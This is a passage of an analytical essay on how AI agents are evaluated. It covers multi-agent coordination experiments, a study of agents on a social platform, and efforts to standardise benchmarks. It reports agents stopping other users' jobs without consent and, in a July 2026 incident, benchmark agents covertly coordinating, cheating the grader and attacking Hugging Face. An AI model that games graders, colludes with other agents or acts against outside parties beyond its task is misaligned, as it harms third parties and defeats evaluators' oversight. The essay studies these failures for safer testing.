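In those teams all the agents had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users and share a limited resource. They compared a *coordinator*, a single agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each user has an agent and the agents can exchange messages. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator did better in all four settings:

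- Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%.
- Programmers shared the machines that test code before a release deadline. The coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value and the team achieved 81%.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. A case counted as a success if the clinic saw the patient in time and rebooked whoever lost a slot. The coordinator succeeded in 84% of cases and the team in 71%.
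- Groups arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the team.

Some requests in the last setting concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator was more likely to meet those too.

The coordinator differs from the team in that it both serves all the users and sees all their information. The clinic test helps separate the effects of these two differences. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team succeeded almost as often as the coordinator (92.8% against 96.8%). When the facts arrived over several calls, the team's success rate fell to 56.9%, while the coordinator's fell only to 92.6%. For this model, the main problem was scattered information. Opus 5's team trailed the coordinator by more than 12 points in both versions. In 80% of the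 cases it missed in the scattered version, some agent had all the facts by the end, so the team often failed to act on information it had.

More communication did not always help. With Opus 5, clinic teams whose agents could not message one another did better than teams whose agents could (81.0% against 69.5%), probably because they could all still read shared patient notes.

The group's total score can also hide bad conduct. In the computing test, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A tester who looked only at the total value would favour agents that many users would not want to share a system with. (A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements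 against people's.)

The best remedy depended on the setting. Adding a leader who ranked jobs by value made computing teams of four and eight better than the coordinator. In the clinic, instructions that included a rule against offering alternatives to a same-day visit raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. A fair comparison, though, would give the coordinator the same instructions.

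Having a leader hardly helped with the shared meals and trips. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but the request had reached its working context in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. When failed Opus 5 teams ran again with no changes, 45.5% succeeded. The success rate was 47.4% when only a leader could place the order, and 73.1% when the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Without the unchanged reruns for comparison, the leader would have seemed to fix almost half of the failures.

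### Agents on a social platform

In these experiments, researchers chose the agents' goals and what the agents could see. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers could observe agents that other people had set up. For *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) collected about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026.

The platform looked busy, and most agents varied what they wrote. To find out whether they were responding to one another, the researchers measured how many words a comment shared with the post above it:

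specificity = J(comment, its post) − average J(comment, ten random posts)

Here J ignores common words such as "the" and is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. If a comment and a post each have four different words and share two of them, J is 2/6, or 0.33. A specificity of zero means the comment would fit a random post as well as its own.

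By this measure, 65% of comments had nothing tying them to their post. Only 5% replied to another comment. By the fifteenth comment on a post, only about a third of the words were new to the discussion. A high message count is therefore poor evidence that agents are working together or influencing one another.

Shared words are also an imperfect measure, because 29% of the comments that had no words in common with their post were still related to it in meaning. A model classified 28% of a sample of 2,000 comments as spam and 22% as off-topic, but half of that sample was deliberately drawn from comments with zero specificity, so these are not rates for the whole platform.

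The agents may also have affected one another despite the low overlap, since an agent could read a post, say nothing about it and act on it somewhere else. Shekkizhar and Earle had no access to the agents' instructions or models, so they could not tell whether an agent wrote spam because its owner had told it to. The agents also had no common task, and a group with a reason to cooperate might behave very differently.

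### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 agents with such a reason created a message board of their own. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

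The trouble began with tasks that could not be solved as intended. Agents given these tasks were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat and found the other agents. The agents tried to find a method that would fool the automatic grader on any task. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal the answers.

The group achieved things that its members could not have achieved alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that risked their own success to get information for the others. A test of one isolated agent could not have shown these sacrifices, because the agent would have had no group to help.

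It is less clear whether the group made its members behave worse. Some agents justified joining the attack by pointing out that others were already doing it. But Anderson notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on it may have been misbehaving already. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving randomly chosen agents access to a board.

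METR's report is strong evidence that such coordination can happen, but the investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. They had about 1,300 full transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also analysed only agents that had used the message board, so the report can't show how often agents in the same position would not take part.

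### Checking that runs are independent

The calculations behind a benchmark score usually assume that one run does not affect another. Connected runs contain less information than their number suggests. If *n* runs fall into groups of *m*, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this many independent runs:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,200 runs in a single group have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, they provide about as much information as 92 independent runs. If none of the 1,200 runs contained a violation, a tester who assumed independence would put the true violation rate below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. Using the equivalent of 92 independent runs instead raises that limit to about 3.3%.

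When runs are connected, the score can also measure the wrong thing. A tester who set out to measure a single agent may end up measuring one that gets help from hundreds of others, and adding more runs will not correct this.

In another case besides the July incident, UK AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Anderson adds that some agents in the institute's tests used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. If any of the ten runs were connected in this way, they should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence about how often an agent misbehaves.

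Separate containers therefore don't guarantee independence, because agents may still share a download service, a storage system or the public internet. Testers can place a unique marker in one run and search the logs of the others for it. They can also repeat some tasks one at a time and compare the results with those from simultaneous runs. A clear difference would suggest that the runs affect one another, though it could also come from an overloaded server. Neither check can rule out every connection, but both cost little compared with investigating an incident like this one, which METR used about $400,000 worth of computing to study.

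### Simulation, observation and incident reports

Controlled simulations are the best way to find causes. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the team and kept the task the same, so they could conclude that adding a safety lead improved the sepsis program. But they chose a task in which safety and cost had to conflict, so a hospital can't use the 59-point gap to estimate how often its own team of agents would make a dangerous choice. The agents might also recognise that the situation is artificial and behave differently.

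Observing agents that people actually use can show how common a behaviour is. But nobody assigned the agents on Moltbook to different conditions, so the data can't explain their behaviour. An incident report shows that a failure can happen outside a planned experiment, and it can trace how the failure developed. But people investigate incidents because something went wrong, so a collection of reports is weak evidence of how often failures happen. Better records would help. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

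Each kind of evidence can show researchers what to look for in the others. After the July incident, for instance, they could give simulated agents impossible tasks, with and without a way to communicate, and search ordinary logs for unexpected contact between agents. Hammond and colleagues also recommend studying how well simulations predict what happens in real use. This matters because remedies that worked in one simulated setting often failed in another.

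Testing a group of agents for safety is easiest when one organisation runs them all and can inspect every log. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation can control. Such failures are also hard to test for, because each organisation can rerun only its own agents. An airline, for example, can't rerun the customers' agents that were competing for the same seat.

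## Why there is no agreed method and what is being tried

An airline can't rerun its customers' agents, but it could agree with other companies on how each company tests its own agents. So far there is no such agreement, even for an agent working alone. There are at least five plausible reasons, and each suggests a different remedy. For example, agreement will come with time if the field is merely young, but waiting won't help if developers are withholding the evidence.

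### A young field, fast-changing agents and expensive tests

Most agent benchmarks are less than four years old. Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, which describes a joint programme with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, notes that researchers, developers and policymakers still define agentic AI differently. The field's youth explains part of the disagreement, and some disputes have shrunk as results accumulated. Careful reruns, for instance, partly explained why studies disagreed about how much scaffolds matter. But more experiments can't settle whether a score should describe a model or a complete agent, because that depends on what the reader wants to know.

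Agents also change faster than testers can validate a test. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons roughly triple during six months spent writing and checking tasks. El Filali and Bedar contrast this with early image-recognition benchmarks, which stayed useful for years. They also cite Ofir Press's suggestion to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. But testers find many faulty tasks by studying agents' attempts, and if every agent fails every task, an impossible task looks the same as a hard one.

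The speed at which agents change helps explain why tests go out of date, but it is a weaker explanation for why testers use different methods. A rule to run each agent five times and publish its scaffold, for example, would still apply when a new model appears. The explanation would be more convincing if testers had already agreed on methods for agents that change slowly.

Cost is also an obstacle. According to El Filali and Bedar, expert graders are so expensive and slow that testers mostly use them to calibrate cheaper methods. But cost isn't the main reason there is no agreed method, because testers often skip good practices that cost almost nothing, such as publishing a scaffold's settings or trying an agent that does nothing. Cost better explains small samples and missing repeat runs.

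### Users who want different things

A developer who wants to know whether an update broke something can use a flawed test, as long as the test stays the same. El Filali and Bedar imagine a small model that drops 20 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions, after a change to its training data. The drop is a useful warning whether or not MMLU measures anything important. Someone choosing between models needs a fair comparison. A scientist who asks whether models can reason needs a test of reasoning, but there is no accepted definition of reasoning, even for people.

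Regulators also differ. The US Food and Drug Administration judges the evidence for an AI system in relation to a particular use. The EU's AI Act calls for standardised evaluations of general-purpose models, which are not built for one particular use.

Testers' different purposes explain well why they disagree about what to evaluate, but they don't explain poor graders. Some faults, such as a unit test that rejects correct code, matter whatever the purpose. Testers with the same purpose also often choose different methods. For example, researchers who all wanted to know how often agents cheat divided the number of cases by different totals, so their published rates can't be compared.

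### Evidence that developers control

The last explanation is that AI companies benefit from a good result and also decide what outsiders can examine. The best-documented case is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR wanted to know how much AI, including agents, was speeding up the company's own research, so the assessment is not an agent benchmark.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outside evaluators would see this information and publish their reasoning. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require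 some redactions.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's study. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

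METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public evidence is mainly the growth in Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks. METR's main analysis puts that growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers with only these figures can't rule out 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

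Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, made the same argument and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument is plausible but convenient for the company, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the redacted text. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

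An earlier document shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

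Limited access to evidence can't fully explain the lack of agreement. METR's team and Anthropic's researchers had both seen the redacted evidence but remained very uncertain about how to interpret it, and METR's team was not unanimous. Publishing everything would let more people examine the evidence, but they might well still disagree. Researchers also disagree about how to test open-weight models, which they can download and run however they like.

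METR has potential conflicts of interest. It took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, and METR says several other AI companies have also given it access and tokens. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

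METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February risk report from the company did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

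The terms of outside review have also changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though the company made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. A consistent gap between developers' own scores and independent ones for the same agent on the same test would be stronger evidence that developers' interests distort results.

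### How computer makers agreed on a benchmark

Machine learning has settled a similar dispute before. Around 2018, chip makers published speed claims that nobody could compare, because each company chose its own model, data and settings. A group of companies and universities launched the MLPerf benchmark in May 2018 and published the first results that December, which suggests that a young field can agree on a method within months if the conditions are right. MLCommons, an industry consortium, now runs the benchmark.

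MLPerf's training benchmark measures how long a computer takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality. For years, one of its tests was to train the image classifier ResNet-50 to 75.9% accuracy. In the *closed division*, entrants must all train the same model in essentially the same way, so the results compare the hardware and the software that drives it. In the *open division*, they may use a different model. Entrants describe the systems they used and can inspect one another's code and logs before the results come out.

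Training time varies with the random starting point, so the rules require a set number of runs for each test, with the result averaged after dropping the fastest and slowest. If five runs take 20, 21, 22, 24 and 33 minutes, the result is 22.3 minutes. The rules also forbid a system from detecting that it is running the benchmark and behaving differently.

Agent testers could copy much of MLPerf's method. Zhu and colleagues want separate tracks for models and complete agents, similar to MLPerf's two divisions, and they cite MLPerf as a benchmark that records the tested system, workload, software and version. Fixed numbers of runs and reviews by competitors would also work for agents. Dropping the worst run would not work for agents, because a single run in which the agent charges the wrong card may matter most.

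MLPerf's founders did not have to argue about what counted as success, because anyone can calculate a classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled pictures. That left only time to measure. But people disagree about what counts as success for agents, as the maintainers showed when they rejected merged code from their own projects.

Test recognition is also harder to detect in a language model than in conventional software. A reviewer can find a special case for a benchmark in the code of a chip maker's software, but a language model may recognise a test, or remember its solution, without leaving anything a reviewer could read.

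The incentives behind MLPerf were probably better as well. Chip makers needed results that customers would believe, and their engineers had the skill and the motive to find faults in a rival's entry. AI companies compete just as hard, but they can publish scores from their own scaffolds without review by rivals. Self-interest still affects MLPerf, because companies choose which tests to enter, and a missing result may mean that the company expected to do badly.

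### What the attempts at agreement have produced

*Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* (2025) aims to define agent evaluation formally, survey its problems and discuss what they mean for regulation. It describes itself as a work in progress, intended to help establish a science of evaluation. It offers a research agenda but no protocol for testers to follow.

The programme run by Brookings, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley has broader aims. It began in 2025, with workshops planned throughout 2026 to build a network of experts, write a research roadmap and develop shared benchmarks, open-source tools and test environments. In August 2026 its public description still presented these as goals. The plans mention the effects of agents inside complex organisations but include no specific test of agents that deal with one another.

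NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched in February 2026, supports industry standards, open protocols and security research. It covers interactions between agents only in connection with identity and authentication, meaning whether an agent can prove who it is and whom it acts for. That would help an airline recognise a customer's agent, but the airline would still not know how well its own agent will deal with the customer's.

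NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The guide covers language models in general and focuses on their capabilities. Princeton University urged NIST in its comments to cover reliability as well. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, offers better statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty of scores. It demonstrates them on 22 models and three sets of questions, but not on agents.

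In July, NIST also opened a testing service called AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a source of exclusive test data, which should reduce contamination because developers can't train on data they have never seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, participation is voluntary, the service will expand in four phases, and NIST warned against reading too much into the first results.

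NIST's AI centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of the year, but since October its documents have used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, NIST, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for handling agents that break their limits during training or testing. Its definition of an agent system includes groups of sub-agents, but it covers preventing and handling incidents and doesn't provide a way to score a group. The centre's latest step is another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released for comment on 24 November. It covers *uplift*, meaning how much AI adds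 to what people can do.

National AI institutes have gone furthest in joint testing of agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. To align their approaches, they tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or posed a cybersecurity threat. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the work dates to July 2025 and three members ran the cybersecurity part. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the results as a basis for a common approach to safety testing in many languages. None of the three topics is about how agents affect one another.

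A year later the same network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published a guide to best practice. NAAIMES (2026) appeared three years after the first agent benchmarks, but it leaves agent evaluations out of its scope. It says that many of its practices apply to them, but that reliability, scaffolds and the set-up of test environments need more attention than it can give. For these it refers readers to NIST's draft, to an example protocol from METR and to the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues.

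Evaluators have adopted shared software faster than they have agreed on shared rules. Inspect, which the UK institute released in 2024, lets testers define a task, an agent and a grader in a standard form and run the agent in a container. Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, does a similar job, and Shi and colleagues used it to run dozens of benchmarks. Inspect can also run several agents that pass work to one another. But Zhu and colleagues point out that shared software doesn't settle what a score describes. It also provides no rule for choosing an agent's partners or rivals.

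### Three proposals

Some people want to standardise procedures now. They argue that nobody defends many of the differences between tests. For example, nobody argues that one laboratory should count crashes as failures while another ignores them, yet that choice alone can move an agent's pass^5 from 100% to 86%. A common rule would remove the difference at once, even if it were not the best rule. The AI Act makes this more urgent because it already requires standardised evaluations, and each company will interpret that requirement for itself until somebody writes the standard.

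The main objection to setting standards early is that they can preserve mistakes. SWE-bench Verified was the closest thing to a standard for coding agents, and companies kept quoting it while its faults distorted the results of the best models. El Filali and Bedar think regulators avoid detailed rules because they would soon be obsolete.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that the industry will probably need shared standards for the risk of losing control of AI, but that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring this risk, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Cotra therefore argues that companies and outside investigators should first publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Cotra admits that METR itself doesn't fully do this, since its report on the Hugging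 Face attack left out the prompts and code behind its analysis.

MLCommons has replaced many of MLPerf's tests over the years but kept the general rules. Agent testers could likewise standardise how they run and report a test without fixing the tasks. This is a good answer to the objection for ordinary benchmarks, but it doesn't help with loss of control, where nobody yet knows which procedure would work.

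Zhu and colleagues would keep several methods and require every score to declare its target. They want each result to come with answers to four questions:

- Is the candidate a model or a complete agent?
- Which parts are fixed, which belong to the candidate, and which does the tester vary?
- Does the result hold for one set of conditions, or for several?
- Which other results can it be compared with?

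Someone reporting GPT-5.5's score in Codex on Harbor-Index might declare that the candidate is a complete agent that includes Codex, that the tasks and graders are fixed, and that the score can be compared with those of other complete agents but not with those in a table of models run in Terminus-2. This would take almost no effort, and developers, buyers and scientists could each keep the test they need.

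But an accurately labelled test can still be a bad one, and Zhu and colleagues accept that valid tasks, valid graders, contamination and statistics all need separate attention. A company could also run several kinds of test and publish only the one that favours its agent. If two agents are equally good, and each of four designs is independently as likely to favour one as the other, the chance that at least one design favours the company's agent is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Declaring the target before the runs start would largely prevent this if companies also had to publish unfavourable results.

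The most radical proposal is to give up general scores and assess one system for one use. An airline, for example, needs to know whether a particular agent, with the airline's policy and tools, will treat its customers correctly. Scores depend so much on scaffolds, rules and other agents that a result from one setup may not apply to another. Testing the airline's own setup avoids this problem, and the airline can also decide which mistakes matter.

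With this approach, however, every organisation has to do its own assessment and repeat it when the model changes. Small companies may not be able to afford that, and buyers would have no way to choose which agents to test. An assessment made for one case is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's study of Anthropic, which was tailored in this way, took more than half a year of full-time work. The approach also doesn't suit a developer that has to judge the risks of a general-purpose model before anyone knows how people will use it.

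A company choosing an agent could reasonably combine the proposals by using published scores with a declared target to pick two or three candidates, then testing those on its own past cases. The comparison would be far more useful if the published scores also followed common rules for crashes, computing resources and repeat runs. These rules are the part of standardisation with the fewest good arguments against it.

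### Whether practice is already converging

Some agreement may be forming without anyone imposing it. El Filali and Bedar condensed several industry guides into one eight-step process, which suggests that much of practitioners' advice overlaps. Testers increasingly use the same software, and official guides increasingly cite the same few documents. If this continues, a formal standard might only need to describe what most people already do.

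But people can give the same advice and still measure differently. In early 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", and Hardy and colleagues found that leaderboards rarely included repeat runs, although nearly every guide recommends them. Two laboratories using Inspect can report different scores for the same model because they chose different scaffolds and spending limits. Shared software can also spread a mistake, as when the official τ-bench code leaked test tasks into an agent's prompt.

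In other measurement sciences, several laboratories check whether they agree by measuring the same sample independently and comparing results. Agent testers could do the same by giving five laboratories one agent and one question, such as how often it breaks an airline's rules, and letting each choose its own method. Answers between 8% and 10% would be strong evidence that the methods are converging, while a spread from 2% to 30% would be strong evidence against it. The institutes' joint exercise is the closest attempt so far, but its participants planned the tests together, so close results would show that testers can follow a common plan, not that they would have chosen the same one independently.
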